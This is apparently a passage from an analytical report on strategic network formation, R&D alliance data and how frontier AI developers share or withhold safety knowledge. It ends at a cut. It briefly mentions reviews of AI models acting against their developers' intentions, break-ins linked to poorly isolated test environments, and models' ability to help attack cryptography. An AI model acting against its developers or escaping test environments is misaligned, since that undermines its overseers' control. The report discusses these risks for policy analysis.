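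The two models differ on what happens to the firms left outside. Persitz's weak firms can all end up alone, because they have too little to offer one another. In König and colleagues' model, two isolated firms will always link if the cost of a link is below 1, so the excluded firms form their own groups, and news circulates only within each group. An analyst who found a split industry would need to know which kind of split it was, because one new link between groups joins all their members, while one new link to an isolated firm connects only that firm.

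In simulations by König, Battiston and colleagues (*On Algebraic Graph Theory and the Dynamics of Innovation Networks*, 2007), firms reached efficient networks only if they waited long enough before deciding whether to keep a link. The benefit of a link takes time to reach a firm through other firms, so a firm that decides too early sees mostly the cost.

### The law of the few

The discussion so far has assumed that every firm has information to share. In *The Law of the Few*, Galeotti and Goyal (2010) let people choose both how much information to gather and whom to link to. The title refers to the finding that most people in social groups get most of their information from a small minority who seem much like everyone else. In a 1955 study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, for instance, about 20% were opinion leaders.

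In this model, information has diminishing returns, and a partner's information is a perfect substitute for one's own. Either side can create a link alone by supplying all the resources it requires, but both sides then see what the other has gathered. If a link takes fewer resources than finding everything out for oneself, every robust outcome has a core that gathers information and a periphery that only links to the core. The core's maximum size doesn't depend on the size of the group, so the share who gather shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

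In an example from the 2008 version of the paper by Galeotti and Goyal, y units of information are worth ln(1 + y), and each unit costs 0.5 to gather. Someone working alone gathers one unit, because more would add less value than it costs, and gets a net payoff of 0.19. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has seven members and that forming a link costs 0.3. One member, the hub, gathers one unit, and the other six link to the hub and get 0.39 each. The hub gets 0.19, the same as it would alone.

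This star is the best equilibrium because it avoids duplicated work and uses the fewest links. But the hub stops at one unit of information because it considers only its own use. The group's total payoff would be highest if the hub gathered 13 units, rising from 2.6 to about 10.2, though the hub would then be far worse off than if it had stayed alone.

*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) describes the same tension in a model where people choose between a familiar option and a risky new one. Good connections spread the results of experiments quickly, which tempts people to wait for others to experiment.

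Galeotti and Goyal also explain most clearly who becomes the hub. If one member can gather information even slightly more easily than the others, and links aren't too hard to form, that member is the hub in every robust outcome. This fits the surveys, in which opinion leaders differ only slightly from other people.

The hub of a network can be a member that gathers no information itself. When information passes from partner to partner without loss, one member can do all the gathering, while the member that is easiest for the others to link to becomes what Galeotti and Goyal call a connector. The connector links to the gatherer, and everyone else links to the connector. By the same logic, a third party that does no research could be the hub if it is easy enough to deal with.

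The result depends heavily on one member's information being able to replace another's, an assumption that *Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents* (2015) relaxes. When members' information overlaps a great deal and link costs are low, a few members still do all the gathering. Without any overlap, everyone gathers, whatever the link cost. Members may still link to one another, but no small group supplies the rest.

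### Who pays for a link

The models' predictions about hubs differ partly because the models make different assumptions about who spends resources on a link. In the connections model and in the models of Persitz and of König and colleagues, both sides spend resources and either can refuse the link, so the hub drops partners who bring it too little. In Galeotti and Goyal's model, the hub spends nothing on incoming links and has no reason to turn anyone away.

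In the seven-firm example, at a cost of 2.25 per side, a weak firm would gain by joining a gate that already had the other three, even if it paid the full 4.5 itself, because membership would be worth 5.5 to it. But the first weak firm to join would get only 4, so someone would have to take a loss at first.

*Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks* (Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues, 2026) takes one-sided payment furthest. In its model, firms are identical, and each values all the routes that start from it, with longer routes worth no more than shorter ones. The paper proves that every equilibrium is a core-periphery network in which each peripheral firm links to every core firm, counting the empty and complete networks as extreme cases. The proof relies on imitation: if a link is worth its cost to one firm, then any firm that would be at least as well connected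 after copying it gains even more from doing so. Firms therefore keep copying one another's links until they all have the same core as partners.

This rules out a hub-and-spoke network with several hubs, which Persitz finds stable. A second route to the same firm adds a lot when all routes count, but nothing when only the shortest path does. In Arieli and colleagues' model, a weak firm would therefore depend on a single hub only if the core had just one member.

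Arieli and colleagues also judge hubs the most harshly. In their model, the best network is always either complete or empty, so any core-periphery network between those extremes is inefficient. König and colleagues also count routes but find nested networks efficient. This is probably because firms' revenue in their model rises with the logarithm of knowledge, so each extra route adds less, whereas Arieli and colleagues add up every route at full weight.

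Both models assume that having many partners does not make a firm less useful to each of them. Arieli and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 model by Catalano and others, in which each firm divides its influence among its links. In that model, a link to a well-connected firm is worth less than a link to a firm with few partners, and the network tends to break into small separate loops. Whether a core forms may depend on how much a hub has to divide its attention among its partners.

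An R&D alliance needs both firms' agreement, so the models with mutual consent describe it better. They predict that strong firms will turn away weak ones whose inclusion would benefit the group. A firm can read what another has published without anyone's agreement, which is closer to a one-sided link.

### Hubs in the laboratory

Experiments give some support to the one-sided models. In *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) put people in groups of 10 or 50 and let them add and drop links freely for six minutes, the first of which was practice. The person who made a link paid for it. In one version of the game, benefits flowed both ways along links and faded with distance, and the theory predicted a star. The participants came close to forming one, with a few people holding far more links than the rest. Groups of 10 achieved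 nearly 90% of the highest possible total payoff, and groups of 50 more than 80%. Earlier experiments, in which four to six people chose in fixed turns, had not produced stars.

In the other version, benefits reached only the person who had paid for the link, and the best network was a ring. Groups of 10 nearly formed one, but groups of 50 achieved less than half of the possible payoff. People in the large groups tended to link to whoever already had the most links, even though this was generally not their best choice. A hub can therefore form because people follow a rule of thumb, even when the hub doesn't benefit the group.

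*Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games* (2024) reports a result less favourable to the theory. Participants chose their links and how much effort to make, and their effort benefited only themselves and their direct partners. Theoretical models suggest that identical players in such games can sort themselves into a core and a periphery, but the participants didn't, and on average they formed too few links. The paper concludes that a model may need differences between players to explain the core-periphery networks found in practice, which favours Persitz's starting point over that of the models with identical firms. But news doesn't travel beyond direct partners in this game, so the paper leaves open whether identical firms searching for news would also fail to form a core and a periphery.

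## What alliance data show

The experiments show how people choose partners in a game. To see what companies do, researchers use records of their alliances. *The Rise and Fall of R&D Networks* (Tomasello, Napoletano and colleagues, 2013) follows manufacturing firms around the world from 1986 to 2009, as alliance networks grew and then broke up. It finds a few firms with many partners in every period, but its evidence that these hubs formed a core is weaker.

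### From announcements to a network

The data come from SDC Platinum, a commercial database that Thomson Reuters compiled from press releases, articles and other public announcements. The researchers kept the 8,835 alliances that concerned manufacturing firms and had an "R&D" tag. Merging different versions of the same name reduced the number of firms from 16,313 in the raw records to 9,499, of which 55% were American. A company's subsidiaries in different countries still counted as separate firms.

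The researchers linked every pair of members in an alliance, as is usual, so a consortium of ten firms became 45 links. The 8,835 alliances produced 11,827 links. If every alliance had only two members, there would have been at most 8,835 links, so consortia must account for more than a quarter of the total. Tomasello and colleagues call a firm with more than 20 partners a hub, and a firm could qualify by joining a single consortium of 22.

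Companies rarely announce the end of an alliance, so the researchers assumed that every link lasted three years. Since the data begin in 1984, their network begins in 1986. They also tried average durations of one to five years, which changed the level of some measures but not their trends. Firms appear in the network only while they have at least one partner.

### Growth, break-up and unequal partners

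The table gives averages for the start of the period, the peak and the end. The industry rows include partners from other industries.

| | 1986–89 | 1994–97 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All industries** | | | |
| Firms in the network | 207 | 2,846 | 1,069 |
| Share in the largest component | 0.112 | 0.536 | 0.216 |
| Partners per firm | 1.44 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Skewness of partner numbers | 5.85 | 9.65 | 7.03 |
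| Hill estimator | 3.43 | 2.30 | 2.92 |
| Nestedness | 0.791 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| **Computer software** | | | |
| Firms in the network | 74 | 1,145 | 94 |
| Share in the largest component | 0.287 | 0.613 | 0.096 |
| Hill estimator | 3.24 | 2.07 | 3.29 |
| Nestedness | 0.823 | 0.997 | 0.805 |
| **Computer hardware** | | | |
| Firms in the network | 65 | 650 | 40 |
| Share in the largest component | 0.257 | 0.757 | 0.152 |
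| Hill estimator | 2.82 | 1.96 | 4.28 |
| Nestedness | 0.804 | 0.995 | 0.662 |

At the peak, alliances connected roughly 1,500 firms, directly or indirectly, in the network's largest component. Ten years later, that component had about 230. In software, it shrank from about 700 firms to nine, and most of the remaining network consisted of pairs and other small groups. The pharmaceutical network held up much better. It had more firms in 2006–09 than at the peak (666 against 617), though the share in its largest component fell from 66.3% to 33.4%. Researchers disagree about what caused the break-up. *Technology Shocks, Alliances, and Organizational Fields* traces the preceding boom to a shock in information technology.

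Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution, so values between 5 and 10 mean that a few firms had far more partners than the rest. At the peak the average firm had 2.4 partners, while the best-connected firm in the whole study had about 80 at its own peak. *The Emergence of a Small World in a Network*, by Alghamdi, McDonald and Pailthorpe, uses another database to count partners in research joint ventures between 1990 and 2000. The pattern is similar. Most firms had one partner and few had more than three, but Mitsubishi had 56, Mitsui 67 and Philips 91. These are totals for eleven years, so Philips probably had fewer than 91 partners at any one time.

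The Hill estimator measures how quickly very high partner numbers become rare, and a lower value means more extreme hubs. Tomasello and colleagues expect a value of 3 under preferential attachment, a process in which newcomers choose partners with probability proportional to the number of partners each already has. Their estimate at the peak was 2.30, so they conclude that the hubs were more extreme than this process alone would produce.

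That conclusion may be wrong. The formula in their appendix describes the share of firms with at least a given number of partners, for which preferential attachment predicts an exponent of 2. The figure of 3 applies to the share with exactly that number. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the hubs at the peak were slightly less extreme than preferential attachment predicts. Either way, partners were spread very unequally among firms, especially when the network was largest.

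### Did the hubs form a core?

In 1994–97, firms with more than 20 partners allied mostly with firms that had a middling number of partners, and less with other hubs. This isn't visible in the overall correlation between a firm's number of partners and the number its partners had, which was slightly positive (0.115) because firms with few partners tended to ally with one another. The researchers found no such pattern at the start or the end of the period.

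If hubs avoided one another, mid-sized firms would pass information between them and could have high betweenness with only a few partners. But the finding doesn't establish that hubs avoid one another, because it rests on averages and a hub has few other hubs to choose from. For example, six hubs could each have 40 partners, including one another. If each hub's other 35 partners had three partners each, the average partner of a hub would have only 7.6. That average would suggest that hubs preferred smaller firms, even though every hub was allied with every other hub.

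Tomasello and colleagues see a core and periphery in the nestedness scores. An algorithm sorts the table of links so that, in a perfectly nested network, they would all lie in one corner. It then scores how closely the real links match that pattern, with 1 being a perfect match. After the peak, the score for all industries together fell only from 0.999 to 0.994, while the score for computer hardware fell from 0.995 to 0.662. The hierarchy seems to have survived overall but collapsed in hardware.

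Both figures need careful interpretation because the score covers only the largest component, which in hardware was about six firms by 2006–09. For those four years, neither the hardware nor the software scores differ significantly from those of random networks with the same size and density. Too little of either network remained for the scores to show whether a hierarchy among hardware or software firms had weakened.

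In 2006–09, the largest component of the all-industry network contained about 230 firms, and the largest component of the pharmaceutical network contained about 220. Both had a nestedness score of 0.994. The two components probably consisted largely of the same firms, and the surviving hierarchy was probably the drug industry's. Nearly four fifths of the firms in the all-industry network were outside its largest component and did not affect the score.

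The nestedness score of 0.999 at the peak is probably so high because almost all possible links are missing, both in the real network and in the perfectly nested one. In a perfectly nested component, one firm is a partner of all the others, but the best-connected firm in these data had about 80 partners, in a component that at its largest had some 1,500 firms. The score therefore doesn't show that one firm dominated, and it is poor evidence that a small firm would have had trouble bypassing the best-connected one.

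### Which firms formed alliances

Tomasello and colleagues also tested which pairs of firms became partners. They looked at every possible pair in every year and recorded whether it formed an alliance. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they dropped firms with fewer than five alliances over the whole period. That still left about 2.2 million observations, with 2,597 new alliances among them. They compared three explanations:

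- **Accumulative advantage:** firms prefer partners that already have many partners.
- **Similarity:** firms prefer partners like themselves, for instance in industry, country or technology.
- **Multiconnectivity:** firms prefer partners that give them more independent routes to other firms.

The next table shows their coefficients as multipliers for pairs in which both firms had formed alliances before. A value of 2 means that such pairs formed alliances at twice the rate of otherwise identical pairs.

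| Difference between pairs | 1986–97 | 1998–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many partners on average | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Same industry | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Same country | 1.4 | No significant effect |
| Patents further apart in technology, by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two steps apart in the network instead of unconnected | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Components with more routes, by one standard deviation | 0.6 | No significant effect |

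Accumulative advantage held in both periods. Newcomers also favoured well-connected firms. Doubling an established firm's number of partners raised its chance of attracting a given newcomer by about 70% before 1998 and 60% afterwards. This gives some support to the idea that hubs grow because they are already hubs. But the regressions don't measure product quality or research budgets, so a firm might attract partners simply because it excels at research.

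The regressions excluded firms with fewer than five alliances, which removed most of the periphery. Among the remaining firms, pairs with unequal numbers of partners were less likely to form an alliance than equal pairs with the same average. This seems to contradict the finding that hubs allied mainly with mid-sized firms, but that finding came from a different sample.

Tomasello and colleagues emphasize multiconnectivity most, because it is the driver they link to the network's break-up. They measure it with the largest eigenvalue of a firm's component, which König and colleagues also used in their model of knowledge growth. Before 1998, firms in components with a low eigenvalue were more likely to form alliances, which Tomasello and colleagues interpret as a search for more routes to other firms. The effect then disappeared. In their account, firms stopped caring about indirect access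 to others, so the links between distant parts of the network lapsed and the network broke up.

The evidence for this is thin. Adding the similarity measures to the model for established firms before 1998 raised its likelihood-ratio statistic, a measure of fit, by 2,320, and then adding multiconnectivity raised it by only another 16. For pairs that included a newcomer, the coefficient was −0.051 before 1998 and −0.032 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. For established pairs, the change from −0.080 to −0.003 is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

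Consortia may also distort the measure. A single consortium of 20 firms has an eigenvalue of 19, and the highest value in the data is 19.1. A high score could therefore come from one large consortium and be a poor measure of how many routes connect the rest of the component.

### Biotechnology, with better records

Powell, White and colleagues (2005), in *Network Dynamics and Field Evolution*, studied biotechnology in more detail. They followed 482 biotechnology firms from 1988 to 1999, mainly through the industry directory BioScan, which gave the purpose and duration of each agreement. Their network also includes more than 2,300 other organisations that dealt with these firms, including drug companies, universities, government institutes and investors. It counts licensing, finance and sales agreements as well as research agreements.

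This network was far more connected than the one in SDC Platinum. Its largest component held 85.4% of the organisations in 1988 and 98.6% in 1999. Over roughly the same years, the largest component of the pharmaceutical network never averaged more than two thirds of that network, and its share was already falling by 1998–2001. Part of the gap arises because the more connected network includes universities and investors, which a network of manufacturing firms leaves out. A university or investor that deals with many small firms connects them to one another.

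Over the whole period, the most active partner was a third-party hub, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research. A study that left out public bodies would have missed it. By 1998 the NIH was no longer clearly the largest hub, as several drug companies had grown through mergers. The ranking covers only dealings with biotechnology firms, because Powell and colleagues didn't record agreements between two organisations outside biotechnology.

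The biotechnology records also allow a check on the three-year assumption. Each year, between 13% and 21% of existing agreements ended. At the average rate of 16%, an agreement would last about six years. With a fixed life of three years, a third of the agreements in a stable network would end every year. The comparison isn't exact, because licences and investments may last longer than joint research. But six years is outside the range that Tomasello and colleagues tested, and if research alliances last that long, they removed many links from their network that still existed. The break-up would then have been slower and perhaps less complete than their figures suggest.

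The two studies partly disagree about who links with whom. Powell and colleagues reject accumulative advantage as a general rule. In first agreements between two biotechnology firms, each extra tie a partner already had raised its odds of being chosen by 4%. In first agreements between biotechnology firms and other kinds of organisation, each extra tie lowered the odds by 8%. In both cases, firms preferred partners with less collaboration experience.

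Multiconnectivity, measured by how many organisations would have to be removed before a group became disconnected, was better supported, in nine of twelve main tests. Each step up on this scale raised a potential partner's odds of being chosen by 43% for first agreements between biotechnology firms and by 67% for first agreements with other organisations. Two measures of the variety of partners a firm would gain mostly had the opposite effect to the one predicted.

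The disagreement may come largely from how each study separates the two explanations. In Tomasello and colleagues' regressions, every firm in a component has the same multiconnectivity score, so only the number of partners can distinguish a hub from a minor firm within it. Powell and colleagues' measure varies within the component and is high for many of the firms with many partners. The same pattern could therefore appear as accumulative advantage in one study and as multiconnectivity in the other.

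In biotechnology, too, a small share of organisations took part in most new agreements. In 1998, 112 organisations, about 7% of the network, took part in 59% of them. Many of their new partners were newcomers, so the centre of this network was not closed to outsiders.

### How far industries differ

Tomasello and colleagues describe most of their findings as universal because the ten largest industries all show growth followed by decline. Rosenkopf and Schilling (2007), in *Comparing alliance network structure across industries*, emphasise the differences between industries. They compared 32 industries, found that network structure varied substantially, and sorted the networks into types. They then related the structures to features of each industry's technology and products, including how uncertain the technology is and how easily a product divides into modules.

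The two findings are compatible, because industries can rise and fall together and still have different structures. In Tomasello and colleagues' data, the share of firms in the largest component at the peak ranged from 0.294 in medical supplies to 0.757 in computer hardware. Later, pharmaceuticals kept a sizeable component, while software's nearly disappeared. The timing of the boom is therefore more likely to be a general pattern than the shape of the network. None of these figures can be assumed to apply to frontier AI developers.

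### What the databases leave out

These studies depend on what companies disclose. *Understanding the alliance data* (Schilling, 2009) compared five major databases, including SDC Platinum and BioScan, and found that they contain only a fraction of formally announced alliances. But the databases agree closely on which industries and countries form alliances and on how activity changes over time. Schilling also repeated three published studies and got very similar results.

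This supports the boom and decline more strongly than it supports findings about paths. A hub with 40 alliances still looks like a hub if a database misses one of them. But if the database misses a small firm's only alliance, the firm disappears from the data, and if it misses the only link between two groups, one component appears as two. Real networks may therefore be more connected than the data suggest. Comparing databases also can't reveal alliances that companies never announced. If firms became less willing to publicise their alliances after 1997, every database would show a decline.

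Leaving out firms without partners also makes an industry look more connected than it is. Goyal and Joshi's model, for example, often predicts a dominant group. In these data the firms outside that group would be missing, so the group would look like a complete network. The share of firms in the largest component is also calculated only among firms with partners, so it overstates how much of an industry the network reached. Rosenkopf and Padula (2008) note in *Investigating the Microstructure of Network Evolution* that most studies of whether networks combine tight clusters with short paths leave out even more firms, because they cover only the largest component.

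The largest gap in these records is that they don't show what partners learned from each other. According to the review *Strategic alliances and knowledge* (2014), how well knowledge flows between partners depends heavily on factors such as how stable the industry is, how hard the knowledge is to write down, and how much experience the partners have with each other. Two firms three steps apart in the 1994–97 network were connected by a chain of three announced alliances, but the data don't show whether anything one firm discovered ever reached the other.

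## How safety knowledge differs from product research

In the R&D alliance models, whether two firms form a link depends on what each gains from it, what it costs, and what a firm loses when a rival learns something useful. That loss can be large in product research. A developer that finds a way to stop its AI models from helping with an attack may lose much less when a rival copies the method, and may even gain.

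### Leaks in both directions

In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) model research leaks between two firms that sell the same product. Each firm does research to lower its own unit cost, and a share β of each cost cut also reaches the rival for free. If one more unit of output lowers the price by 1, a firm that cuts its own cost by 1 raises its output by (2 − β)/3 and changes its rival's output by (2β − 1)/3. The rival therefore sells less if β is below one half and more if it is above.

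The last two columns below apply their formulas to invented numbers. The highest price any buyer would pay is 10 above the starting unit cost, and research costs the square of the effort.

| Share that leaks | Change in own output | Change in rival's output | Research per firm, decided alone | Research per firm, decided jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 | 2.86 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
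| 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

If none of their findings leak to each other, firms that decide together how much research to do will do less than firms that decide separately, because part of each firm's gain comes from sales the other loses. They will do more if all their findings leak, because a firm deciding alone ignores the benefit its rival gets for free.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such leaks, together with high upfront costs, probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. It suggests that a compulsory mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies themselves, would in effect be a joint venture in this research. Safety research may also be a more extreme case than the bottom row of the table, because a developer may itself be safer once its rivals use its method, whereas in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model a leak never helps the firm that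 did the research.

A single leak rate implies that a firm picks up as much as it gives away. Bruno Cassiman and Reinhilde Veugelers (2002), in *R&D Cooperation and Spillovers*, measured the two flows separately in survey data on Belgian manufacturers. They measured incoming spillovers by how useful a firm found freely available sources such as patents, publications and conferences, and outgoing spillovers by how well it could protect its own results. Firms that learned more from public sources and firms that protected their results better were both more likely to have research agreements. The first group tended to cooperate with universities and research institutes, and the second with suppliers and customers.

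These correlations come from one small country in the 1990s, and the breakdown by partner leaves out rivals. But they suggest that a developer will hesitate to form a link if it can't keep its safety findings separate from its product secrets. A safety link takes staff time and antitrust review by a lawyer, but the larger concern may be that the partner could learn product secrets too.

### The value of a safer rival

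An accident at one developer could hurt all of them, through the damage itself or the regulation that followed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes an extreme version of this in a model of three competing labs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to earn, and each lab's models contribute a third of the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes. One lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by about 1.08.

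The labs in Gan's model don't trade safety findings, but its formulas can be used to calculate the value of such a trade. Suppose one lab finds a method that halves the hazard from its own models, and all three labs keep their current speed. Both columns of the table use Gan's baseline values for the prize and a month's lead.

| Chance of catastrophe before the finding | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
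| Chance of avoiding it if the lab keeps the method | 31% | 79% |
| Chance of avoiding it if all three labs use the method | 50% | 87% |
| Gain in the value of the lab's stake from sharing | 59% | 10% |
| How far the lab could fall behind and still gain | 22 months | 4 months |

A safer rival does not hurt the lab here unless the method also makes the rival faster, and the last row gives the delay at which sharing would stop benefiting the lab. The result depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%, and at those probabilities sharing would raise the value of the lab's stake by only 2 to 4%.

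Some safety methods do help a rival work faster, or at least improve its product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method, and it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Long Ouyang and colleagues found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A developer that kept this method secret would have had a large commercial advantage.

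Safety can also be a selling point. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, raise a firm's costs. When two firms sell nearly identical services, a cut in one firm's accident costs lowers its rival's output by almost half as much as an equal cut in the rival's own costs would raise it. Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every client but their fees don't fully cover that benefit.

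Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers competition among the supplier's clients, not among rival developers. But if developers compete on reliability in a similar way, knowledge about everyday errors works much like product research, and a safer rival takes customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that companies may profit from safety if customers or regulators demand it, but that fierce competition can push them to neglect it. For that reason, the paper urges labs to do safety research together.

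How much a developer loses by sharing a finding therefore depends on the finding. Anthropic's July 2026 break-ins embarrassed the company, but its warning about poorly isolated test environments gave rivals almost nothing they could sell.

### Racing with common safety knowledge

Shared safety knowledge may also change how fast rivals want to raise their capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share all their safety knowledge. Their common safety level rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to raise its own capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are at or below the safety level. While either is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at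 rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the safety level. Two equally capable firms start exactly at that level. If they advance only as fast as it rises, each firm's future profits are worth

**1 / (r − g(α − β))**

times its current yearly profit, where r is the rate at which it discounts the future. If both race forever, they are worth

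**1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)**

Pacing is therefore better for both when the hazard λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race, λ must be above 5% a year when g is 0.5, or above 2% a year when g is 0.8.

The firms may race anyway. When they are equally capable, neither can lower the risk by pausing alone, because the risk depends on whichever firm is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. In between, either can happen. Faster progress in safety favours pacing.

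In Gan's model, better safety research speeds up the race. When it becomes 25% more productive at all three labs, they put more of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if their speeds stayed the same. Across Gan's higher settings, the faster race offsets 26 to 34% of the safety gain.

The disagreement seems to come from the different effects of safety knowledge in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the speed at which firms can advance without risk, so they give up less speed by holding back. In Gan's model, the risk never reaches zero, and delay removes less danger when firms have more safety knowledge. Which effect is larger for real developers is an open question.

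Neither model explains why developers would share safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't produce or pay for it, and they can't withhold it. Gan fixes each lab's safety effort in advance and studies publication only of capability findings. If every lab published these immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. The period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field would then last 69 months instead of 18. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals also read what they publish.

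### What developers publish

Developers publish much of their safety knowledge in system cards, which they release with new models to report safety test results. Some cards include an outside assessment. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, the independent evaluator METR assessed how well Anthropic's model could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted the summary of its assessment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

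System cards began as a voluntary practice, and companies didn't always follow it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until weeks later. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card and published one in August.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategic work in generative AI. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might have looked like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the sources are right, DeepMind could have told OpenAI about the weaknesses privately without appearing hostile, so developers with a direct link can sometimes share safety knowledge that they wouldn't publish.

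Some disclosure is now a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Rivals don't see these incident reports, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

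The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a full safety report on each of their most capable models, but they publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

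None of these rules requires an authority to share incident reports with other developers. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar gap because, as Gan points out, it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

### Evidence that could help a rival

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

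The estimate is public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

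Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. His proposal would let a second body that doesn't compete with Anthropic check the evidence without passing it to rivals.

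Anthropic was more open about the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers this danger. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it removed nothing. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier exercise on similar risks, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists few redactions that affected its conclusions.

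This pattern suggests that Anthropic withheld the later evidence because of its commercial value. The comparison is imperfect because the misalignment review drew only on an internal risk report, while the acceleration study used extensive internal data, which left more to redact. Still, evidence that AI is speeding up research at a company can reveal how the company achieved it. A rival could use that evidence as product research, even if METR collected it to judge a danger.

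METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders who saw only the public version would have had less basis for challenging Anthropic on the threshold.

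The secrecy may also make it harder for companies to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when each firm sees its rival's internal capabilities only after a delay, because a firm that breaks away can build a longer lead before the other responds. Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for companies to pace frontier development, but the redactions that protect Anthropic's lead also make it harder for rivals to judge how fast it is moving.

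### Weaknesses that could help an attacker

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates.

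They did publish the remedy, which is for organisations to move to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

Rivalry between the two companies explains little of this secrecy, since each had made discoveries of its own. The danger is that attackers will learn a method, and every additional person who knows it could leak it. A private channel for sharing such methods is therefore risky even between companies that trust each other. It is also of little use to a company that only wants to protect its own systems, because it can follow the public advice.

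Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A third developer that wanted to test its own model for this ability would probably benefit from knowing at least part of the method, as well as the advice. The US government had heard from both companies and could decide whom to tell. It referred to the discoveries in a public announcement on December 2, three days before the companies' own statement, which leaves open whether they showed each other the details.

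Withholding a method may only delay its discovery by others. The two companies acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two labs found weaknesses independently, which supports her view.

### When firms publish half their news

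In the METR and cryptography cases, the public learned the main conclusion while a small group kept the details. The seven-firm example from Persitz's model can show how such partial publication might change a network. His model does not include publication, so the following illustration is invented and is not one of his results.

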